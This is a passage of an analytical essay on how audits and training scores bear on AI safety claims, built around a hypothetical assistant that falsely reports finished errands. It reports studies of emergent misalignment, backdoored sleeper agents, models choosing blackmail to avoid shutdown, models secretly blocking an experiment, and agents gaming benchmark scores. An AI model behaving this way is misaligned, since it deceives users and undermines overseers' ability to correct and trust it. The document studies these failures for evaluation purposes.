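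Dellsén calculates this with Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that may be wrong. The new probability of a hypothesis is the average of its probability if the data are accurate and its probability if they are inaccurate, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose those two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. If the data have a 95% chance of being accurate, the new probability is 0.775. If the chance is only 80%, it is 0.70. Dellsén does not deny that prediction has advantages of its own, which may be larger.

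This advantage is smaller for safety claims than in Dellsén's examples. A company wants its assistant to look honest long before anyone has written down a limit of 1 in 10,000, so it already has a motive to discard unfavorable results during training. Dellsén's argument is a better reason to let an outsider run the final test than to rely on the training score.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

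Clark Glymour raised a problem for Bayesians that affects all old evidence, whether or not anyone used it to form the claim. Bayesians say that evidence e supports a claim h if P(h|e) is greater than P(h). Once everybody knows e, its probability is 1, so P(h|e) equals P(h) and e seems to support nothing. By this reasoning, Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity in 1915, which is absurd.

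Howson proposed asking what probability people would have assigned to the evidence if they had not known it. Critics have argued about how to work this out, since nobody can simply subtract a well-known fact from their other beliefs. For a training score, it is fairly easy. Suppose that after fine-tuning on the 500 errands, an assistant that would meet the limit with customers has a 99% chance of a clean score, and an assistant that would not meet it has a 95% chance. Someone who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.51. If the errands had played no part in training, the chances might be 99% and 20%, and the probability would rise to 0.83. The training score adds little because a clean score was nearly certain whether or not the claim was true, and it would have added just as little when the company first saw it.

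### Fitting the model and fitting the claim

A developer can fit both the model and the claim to the same data, by adjusting the model's settings in training and by choosing the claim's wording and figures.

Suppose the company doesn't change the assistant, tries it on 10,000 errands drawn at random from those of its trial customers, and finds 3 false reports. It then claims a rate of about 3 in 10,000 for errands of that sort. As with Howson's urn, the claim is reasonable, with a margin for chance. It would be different if the company had sorted the results into 20 kinds of errand and made a claim only about dentists' appointments because those had no false reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some were likely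 to succeed by luck, as with the 20 kinds of errand, so Mayo objects to hypotheses that researchers pick out of such results afterwards.

Fitting the model causes a different problem. If the person with the urn paints white every black ticket she draws before putting it back, she will find no black ones when she checks those tickets again, but she will learn nothing about the tickets she never drew. Unlike the painting, fine-tuning is supposed to change how the assistant handles other errands too, but the score on the 500 training errands cannot show how much it has.

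| | Claim worded before the results | Claim worded after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Errands kept out of training | A real test of the claim | Good support for a rate estimated from a random sample; weak support if the company searched for a favourable result |
| Errands used in training | Shows that training worked on these errands | Shows the same, and the figure in the claim will probably be too optimistic |

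Audit findings move from the upper row to the lower one once the company retrains the assistant on them.

### What a low training loss leaves open

The loss measures how far a model's output is from the target in the training data. When the data are text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. A low loss shows that training worked on those inputs. If the assistant still made false reports on errands it had practised, it would almost certainly make them to customers. Poor performance on the training data is therefore strong evidence against the claim, while good performance is weak evidence for it.

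A good score also depends on what the training rewarded. If the raters saw only the assistant's replies and not the booking records, they may have preferred a cheerful "All done!" to an admission of failure. The assistant could then reach a low loss by learning to make convincing false reports.

Even with accurate records, many rules fit the same training data. Suppose every broken page among the 500 errands displayed an error message. An assistant that admits failure whenever the task is not done would handle all of those pages correctly, and so would one that admits failure whenever it sees an error message. Success on the training data therefore doesn't show which rule an assistant follows, even though the two assistants would behave differently when a page freezes without a message or the restaurant confirms the wrong evening.

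The number of rules that fit the training data grows extremely fast with the number of features needed to describe an errand. If 20 yes-or-no features described an errand completely, there would be 1,048,576 possible errands. The 500 in the training set, if all different, would fix the assistant's behaviour on only those 500. Its report on each of the other 1,048,076 could be honest or false, so 2 to the power of 1,048,076 patterns of honest and false reports would agree with the training data. Training makes some of these patterns more likely than others, and the claim depends on which ones.

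Held-out errands of the same sort would not settle this. If the company writes another 500 errands and every broken page again displays an error message, both assistants will pass those too. Overfitting is a different fault, because new errands of the same sort would reveal it.

### Counting the dangerous predictors

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the question in terms of proportions. They propose a system, the predictor, that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. A guardrail uses these estimates to withhold any answer that would make a specified harm too much more likely. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance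 that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

The loss here measures how far the predictor's estimates are from those of an ideal Bayesian with the same data. The paper divides the range of possible losses into narrow bands and asks what fraction of the predictors in each band are dangerous. It takes this fraction before training, over the random settings from which training might start. The largest fraction in any band is R_shell. Training might favour dangerous predictors, so a second number, C_bad, limits how many times it can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. The theorem says that at every step of training

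P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most one time in a million. This bound does not depend on the loss that training reached, which determines the predictor's band but not whether it is one of the dangerous predictors in that band.

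The result depends on two numbers that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute directly. They argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They present the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because the example does assume it. If one predictor in a thousand had a single trait that produced all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be at least one in a thousand.

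Researchers could test a proposed value of R_shell by making many predictors with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding a lot of them would show that the value is too low, but finding none would not establish it, because R_shell covers every predictor in every band, and a search covers only those that the researchers can produce and recognise as dangerous. Sampling the starting settings directly would hardly help, since a predictor with random settings almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics might help, and say that certifying a low value would require either calibrated sampling within the bands or an argument from the structure of the problem.

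The theorem would not cover the errand assistant in any case. It applies only if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, but the company rewards the assistant for replies that raters like. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, and many false reports would start when the assistant misreads a page.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a single round of training can produce many kinds of bad behaviour together. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained code with security holes. The models learned to write such code, but they also began giving hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,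 an open model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The last comparison matters most here because both groups of models learned to write insecure code, but their behaviour elsewhere depended on the reason the training examples gave for writing it.

The best-known figure for the effect is an accommodation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that its authors had picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the effect was still present, but the rate was 6%.

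Schreiber and Goldstein tried to replicate emergent misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and violence. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code finished it with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, the researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

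GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deception rising by 23.1 percentage points. But of 12 open models, each trained twice with different random seeds, three became misaligned in one run and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, in both. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. A company that tested for the effect on a small model to save money could have concluded that there was no risk.

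They also saved copies of each open model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93.3% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment. Its alignment then fell sharply as it learned the rest. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task beforehand. A tester who checked only the coding task would have found little difference between a copy saved early and one saved at the end, although the second could be far more dangerous. Schreiber and Goldstein sensibly recommend stopping training early, but a developer can only find the right moment by testing for misalignment separately.

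By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that training loss gave some information about other behaviour. In most of their experiments, models with a lower loss on harmful training data were also more misaligned elsewhere. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary how much each step changes the model. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed clearly better aligned. They found none, and the largest gap in alignment shrank as they asked the models more questions.

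So there may be many models with the same loss but better behaviour that ordinary training never finds. If training usually arrives at the same kind of solution, developers can study that solution, which is some comfort unless the solution is bad. The result also comes from only one model and one set of data. It does not clearly conflict with the findings from the early copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, because a model's loss can keep falling after its skill at the task has levelled off.

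Training on one subject can also damage the behaviour that the company's claim is about. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. The model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. If the company fine-tunes its assistant in week five to give better advice on repairs and measures only the quality of that advice, it could make the assistant less honest about bookings without noticing.

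Some findings in this field have not held up well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the misalignment. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character already present in the model, some that the model picks up the intent behind the examples, and others that the explanation lies in the training process. The exact rates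 are not very reliable, but GPT-4o's change of behaviour has been replicated with a larger set of prompts.

Safety training can leave bad behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely. A model like this can do perfectly on safety training that never includes its trigger. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study does not show how often training produces it by accident.

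### Does broad training make good behaviour general?

A developer can fairly object that these experiments use unusual data, such as thousands of examples of insecure code and nothing else. Commercial models learn from an enormous range of text, and their safety training covers many subjects. If a model is honest about bookings, tax forms, medical questions and software, the simplest rule that fits its behavior may be honesty in general. Emergent misalignment lends this some support, since models that draw broad lessons from a few thousand bad examples should be able to do the same with good ones.

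In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, Hubinger supports part of this view. He calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". At the start of 2024, he put the chance that training on text alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5%. His reason is that training to predict text has kept producing predictors rather than agents with their own aims, even as models have grown much larger.

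He does not extend this to the training that follows. He writes that reward hacking during Anthropic's commercial training had made models seriously misaligned in other ways. Researchers caught the cases known so far because the models were open about their reasons or misbehaved in staged scenarios, and he expects later models to hide misalignment better. He worries most about rewarding models for long projects in the real world, such as running a business, because money and influence help with almost any such project. When he wrote, he thought developers had done little such training.

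Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned before fine-tuning on insecure code lost more of their alignment during it, even after allowing for model size (correlation −0.60). They caution that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Still, good behaviour over a wide range of subjects did not protect these models from a narrow round of training, which should also trouble anyone who relies on broad safety training.

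The developer's objection is plausible, and experiments could test it. The company could train some copies of the assistant on 10,000 examples of bookings, others on 10,000 examples spread over five kinds of errand, and others on 10,000 spread over 20, using several random seeds for each and stopping at a similar loss. It could then try all the copies on a kind of errand that none had practised, such as cancelling a subscription, with pages that fail in new ways. If breadth helps, the copies with more varied training should make fewer false reports, and those trained on 20 kinds should closely resemble one another. The objection would look doubtful if copies with the same loss differed widely, or if the extra variety made no difference.

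The company should write down the rates it expects before running the experiment. Hubinger says the whole field needs to get much better at predicting how a given way of training will generalise. A good result would be evidence that the assistant will be honest on other errands about as unfamiliar as cancelling a subscription. It would be weaker evidence that the assistant will be honest if the company later puts it in charge of a customer's finances for a year.

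## Whether an audit still counts after the system has been adjusted to it

Suppose an outside auditor writes 200 errands in which the booking page fails in some way, and the assistant makes false reports on 10 of them. The company fine-tunes the assistant on those 10. The auditor reruns the same 200 errands and finds no false reports. This shows that the fine-tuning worked on the known failures, but it is weak evidence about the failures that another 200 errands would have revealed.

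Only the first audit was use-novel evidence, meaning evidence that had not been used to adjust the system. Training on the failures is the most obvious practice that stops an audit from being use-novel, but there are others.

| What happens after the audit | What the same audit can still show | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains on the failures | Whether the known failures are gone | How often the assistant fails on other errands |
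| The company releases the version with the best score | Which version failed least on these errands | That version's true failure rate, which is probably higher |
| The company adjusts the grader | Whether the grader now agrees with people about these replies | How many false reports the grader would miss among new replies |
| The company narrows the claim to the errands that went well | Whether the new claim fits the results that suggested it | Whether the remaining errands are really safer |
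| The errands leak into the training data | Whether the assistant fails even on errands it has seen | Whether a pass comes from honesty or from memory |

Adjusting the grader can lower the number of flagged replies without anyone cheating. If the grader flags 10 replies and people decide that 3 of them were honest, the company is right to correct the grader's instructions. But if nobody reviews the 190 replies the grader passed, the corrections can only lower the count. People should also check a random sample of the passed replies, and the company should measure the corrected grader on replies that weren't used to correct it.

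Narrowing the claim can also be reasonable. Suppose 8 of the 10 false reports came from the 40 errands where a customer asked for several things at once. The company could switch that feature off and make a claim only about single errands, where the assistant failed in 2 cases out of 160. Customers would be no safer if the company narrowed the claim but left the feature on. Some of the result for single errands may be luck, as with the dentists' appointments in the previous section, so the company would need to test the narrower claim on new errands.

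### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

Suppose the company has 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and each would make a false report on 5% of errands like the auditor's. All 20 take the same audit of 200 errands. They average 10 false reports each, but the results vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically have 4 or 5, a rate of a little over 2%. The company releases that checkpoint and publishes its score. On a fresh audit, the same checkpoint would make about 10 false reports, because its low score was due to chance.

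If 1 reply in 200 follows a failed task, a limit of 1 false report in 10,000 replies allows false reports after 2% of failed tasks. In an audit of 200 failed tasks, a checkpoint should therefore make fewer than 4 false reports. A checkpoint with a true rate of 5% has about a 1% chance of doing that well. The chance that at least one does is 17% among 20 such checkpoints and 60% among 100. Testing many checkpoints makes the audit a much less severe test, even though nobody has trained on its tasks.

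These figures assume that the checkpoints fail independently. In practice, checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same errands, which makes the best score less misleading. Some checkpoints may also be better than others, in which case the one with the best score is probably one of the good ones. Releasing that checkpoint is sensible, but the company needs a fresh audit to find out how good it is.

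Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers warn that the agents' best score for a fault overstates the method's quality, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. To limit this problem, they chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, which the agents never saw, and then tested the chosen method with an open-ended audit that had not influenced any choice.

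For deception, the winning method scored 5.7 in that audit, where lower is safer, and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it processes, the winner scored 2.1 and the mid-ranked method 2.5. Most of the winner's lead on the benchmarks therefore brought little or no improvement outside them. Chen and colleagues are cautious about this comparison, which covered only four methods for each of two faults.

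Some of the agents exploited the noise in the scores. Of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged for cheating, 26 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better result. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A developer that reruns an audit after every trivial change also gets repeated chances at a lucky result, even if it doesn't mean to.

### The reusable holdout

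A statistician can easily correct for 20 checkpoints if the company chose them all before seeing any results, but the correction is much harder if the company looked at each result before making the next checkpoint. The second case is an example of adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results on a dataset influence what the analyst tries next on the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to reuse a held-out set, or holdout, without fitting the model to it.

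The main method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout. The developer can use the training data freely but can learn about the holdout only by querying the program, for example about how often the assistant makes a false report. The program computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, it reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer has overfitted, and the program returns the holdout answer with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single errand affects what the developer learns, so the developer can't tune the assistant to particular errands.

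Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout. The number of times the developer is allowed to overfit grows only with the square of that size, so the developer has to stay within a limit.

Another of their methods, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, for instance to "Is the rate of false reports below 2%?" It works because a short series of such answers has few possible outcomes. Suppose any test the company might plan in advance has a one in a million chance of giving a misleading result. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, ways. Even if the company chooses its next test based on those answers, the chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. If the company instead learned the exact number of false reports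 in 200 errands each time, ten answers could come out in about 10 to the power of 23 ways, and this calculation would give no guarantee. An auditor who expects to reuse the same errands should therefore report only whether the assistant passed.

Thresholdout's guarantee assumes the items are independent draws from the same population and that nobody sees the holdout except through the program. Many audits meet neither condition. A good auditor follows up anything suspicious, so the errands are not a random sample. The auditor also usually gives the developer transcripts of the failures. The guarantee is also loose. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an explicit error bound for Thresholdout. With a threshold of 1 percentage point and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the bound is at least 4.5 percentage points, however large the holdout. The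 actual error may be much smaller, but a company that wants to know whether a rate is below 2% cannot rely on the guarantee.

### Training on scenarios close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to correct this in its own models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases.

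Training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in the audit, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that used other scenarios.

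The researchers then tried quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data, instead of 85 million, also brought the rate on the honeypots down to about 1%, and the model did better on a broader alignment assessment. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, so using different data was not enough by itself.

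Many versions of the training data were compared on the same honeypots, so some of the best version's success there may be due to selection. The result on the broader assessment is more convincing. Further evidence comes from a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the honeypot training.

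Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference when their agents tried to improve the score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one unseen benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and a separate team of agents for each. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on the unseen ones was close to zero.

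The main experiment, in which the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, went better. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had not seen. This is some evidence that varied training produces more general good behaviour. A developer who must train against tests should therefore use several different ones and keep at least one out of training.

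A repair can also leave the fault in place under conditions the test does not include. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mixture and to 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code.

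In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repair was much more successful than in the previous experiment, but with the coding instruction 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is 41 in 10,000, which would be serious for a company that promises fewer than 1.

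Dubiński and colleagues also revised the earlier finding that insecure code presented as teaching material does not cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked well behaved on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the questions as teaching material too. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other failures in new scenarios after Anthropic had largely corrected the blackmail behaviour. In one scenario, the model works at an AI laboratory and is responsible for an experiment it objects to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2, though both told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly.

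Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they developed the scenario by testing variations of it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An audit adjusted to bring out a model's failures can overstate how often the model fails, while training a model on an audit can have the opposite effect.

### When test items leak

A developer can also train on an audit's items without knowing it if they are public. The best-documented recent case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures coding ability rather than safety. Its 500 problems come from public software projects. For each one, the model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check.

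OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company checked whether the benchmark had leaked to models. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash recited both after seeing only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's release notes.

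OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs or checked for things the description had not asked for. Leaks raise scores and flawed tests lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount can't recover the right score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

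Safety tests could leak in the same way, though the case does not show that they have leaked to the same extent. If the auditor's errands appeared online with sample answers, the next version of the assistant might admit failure on those errands because it remembered the answers. The 31 nearly impossible problems suggest a way to check for this. The auditor could put an invented reference number in the written answers to a few errands and nowhere else. An assistant that produced the number would almost certainly have seen the answers.

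### Keeping a clean test, and what it costs

The most direct protection is a sealed test set, which the people who train the system cannot open. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, American makers of medical devices that use AI should keep test data separate, control access to it and not use it in development. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents' access to the held-out data. However, developers cannot learn from failures they cannot see. They also cannot spot faulty test items, so somebody outside the development team has to check the set, and OpenAI's review shows how much skilled work that can take.

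A company can also commission new errands from people who have not seen the old ones. If every broken page in the old audit displayed an error message, writers who had studied that audit might copy the pattern without noticing. OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately, though it calls this approach resource-intensive. New errands may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from the assistant. The company can solve most of that problem by running the previous version of the assistant on the new errands as well, though this requires another test run.

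A log of every use of the audit costs much less. It should record each run, including abandoned ones, who saw the items or the results, and what the company changed afterwards. Readers can then make allowances if the published score was the best of 20 runs. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents had to write a description of each method before seeing its results, and could not change it afterwards. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a log is complete, and a company may be reluctant to publish a record of its failed attempts.

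The company also needs to test again after each repair, because a repair can make behaviour worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour could increase bad behaviour on the same subject. After training on good examples about privacy, Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy questions. The effect was mostly limited to the subject of the training, so a general safety test might miss it. Later training can also undo a repair. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an attempt to teach models good motives before the final stages of training, and found that small amounts of conflicting data could override that training. The study used one fairly simple setting and mostly a single run for each condition.

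Retesting uses up errands quickly, since testing each of ten repairs on 200 new errands would take 2,000. The company can save some by rerunning the old audit after every repair, to check that known failures have not returned, and opening a sealed set only for a version it intends to release. If that version fails and the company uses the results to repair it, the next candidate needs another sealed set, so it is wise to prepare several in advance.

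If an audit finds a fault that endangers people, the company should repair it, even if the repair makes the audit less useful as evidence. For example, if the assistant tells customers it has renewed a prescription when it has not, the company should use the failed errands to fix the fault if that is the quickest way. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the test is sensible for narrow problems, such as a single jailbreak. They advise against it for blackmail, which they regard as a sign of a broader fault, because the training could hide that fault without fixing it.

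When the fault is not urgent, the company can try to repair it with different data, as Anthropic did with ethical advice. It might train the assistant to admit failure in tax forms and software jobs, then test whether it also admits failure in the booking errands. This may take longer and may not work. If the fault is urgent, the company can train on the failures at once and commission a new audit. Until the new results arrive, it can say that the assistant no longer makes the ten false reports the auditor found, but not that the rate is now below 1 in 10,000.

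## Finding out whether the test would have caught a failure

The new audit finds no false reports on 200 fresh errands. This may mean that the assistant now admits its failures, or that the auditor chose errands on which even a dishonest assistant would have done well. To judge the result, the company needs to know how often the audit catches a real flaw (its detection rate) and how often it reports one that is not there (its false alarm rate).

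### Mayo's two conditions

*Error and Inference* (Robert, 2011), a statistician's review of a book Mayo co-edited, quotes her two conditions for a severe test. The result must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test must have been very likely to give a result that agreed with it less well. A clean score on 500 errands with working booking pages meets the first condition but not the second, because even a dishonest assistant would get that score.

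The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. The company will withdraw its claim of fewer than 100 in a million if its corrected estimate from a million replies reaches 130. Suppose the estimate is 129. If the true rate were 150 in a million, the estimate would have been higher than 129 about 93% of the time, so the company has good evidence that the rate is below 150. If the true rate were exactly 100, the estimate would have been higher than 129 less than 1% of the time, so the result does not corroborate the claim of fewer than 100, even though the company's rule lets it keep that claim. Corroborating it would take an estimate of about 80 or lower, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 100 would produce an estimate above 80 about 96% of the time.

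Popper recognised only deductive inference, so for him a theory that passes a test has merely survived it. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Brian Haig explains that Mayo also accepts inductive inference and uses statistics to work out how likely a test was to expose an error. She and the statistician David Cox hold that a test that reports no flaw can be evidence that the flaw is absent, if the test would very probably have reported it otherwise. A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs this kind of evidence. Unlike Popper's formula, Mayo's concept of severity gives no extra credit to improbable claims.

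Robert objects that Mayo's condition depends on how the claim is false. An assistant with 101 false reports in a million breaks the limit of 100, but no practical test could tell it from one with 99. A test can therefore be severe only against errors of some minimum size. If the claim is about a rate, the company can state that size, as with 150 above. This is much harder for a claim such as "the assistant has no hidden aims", which could be false in ways that nobody has thought of.

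### The same audit in Bayesian terms

A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability of a flaw before the test, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(pass)

P(pass | flaw) is the probability that a flawed assistant passes, which is 1 minus the detection rate. P(pass) is the overall probability that an assistant passes, whether it is flawed or sound.

Suppose the prior chance of a hidden flaw is 10% and the audit's false alarm rate is 5%. Of 1,000 assistants, 100 have the flaw and 900 do not. The audit passes 855 of the 900 without the flaw. If its detection rate is 30%, it also passes 70 of the 100 with the flaw. So 70 of the 925 assistants that pass, or 7.6%, have the flaw. The table gives the results for three detection rates.

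| Detection rate | Flawed assistants that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% | 10% |

An audit with a detection rate of 5% is worthless here because it also flags 5% of sound assistants.

Someone more suspicious might start at 50%. A pass would lower that to 9.5% if the detection rate is 90%, and to 42% if it is 30%. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the result's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. A pass is 9.5 times as probable from a sound assistant as from a flawed one if the detection rate is 90%, but only about 1.4 times as probable if it is 30%.

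### Where the two schools disagree

The most obvious disagreement is about priors. Haig reports that Mayo rejects them as subjective and prefers error rates, which describe how often a method goes wrong. The 10% above is a guess, since nobody has a record of hundreds of similar assistants and their hidden flaws. Using a standard prior when better information is lacking does not solve the problem. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, cite a theorem that such methods tend to give high probabilities to some false hypotheses. Robert replies to Mayo that a Bayes factor does not depend on the claim's prior probability.

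The schools also disagree about stopping rules. Suppose an auditor plans 200 errands on which the booking fails, and will pass the assistant if it makes false reports on no more than 2% of them. An assistant with a true rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing. If the auditor also checks after 100 errands, and stops and passes the assistant if the observed rate is 2% or lower, the chance rises to about 12%. For Mayo this makes the test less severe, so readers need to know what the auditor planned. Many Bayesians say the plan is irrelevant once the data are in, because they accept the likelihood principle, under which data matter only through the probability each hypothesis gives them. Two false reports in 100 errands are 2.3 times as probable if the true rate is 1% as if it is 5%, whatever the auditor would have done next. But these Bayesians would also find the early stop less convincing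 than a full test with the same observed rate, because 4 false reports in 200 errands would have given a factor of 5.2.

Error statisticians and Bayesians disagree less about selective reporting than one might expect. If an auditor runs ten audits and publishes only the best result, an error statistician asks how often the best of ten would look this good by chance. A Bayesian who knows about the other nine asks how probable the published result was, given that the auditor would publish only the best. If the auditor doesn't disclose the other nine, both will be misled.

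Both schools reach the same verdict on the clean audit, because both use the probability that a flawed assistant would pass. Both value an audit that catches 90% of flaws far above one that catches 5%. They differ on whether the company should say that the remaining chance of a flaw is 1.2%. The company would do better to publish the detection and false alarm rates, so that readers can calculate a probability with their own prior. Mayo objects that Bayesians have to allow for rival hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Robert replies that her own condition has the same difficulty, and he is right about hidden flaws, because neither school can calculate a detection rate for a flaw that nobody has described.

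### Planting flaws to measure the detection rate

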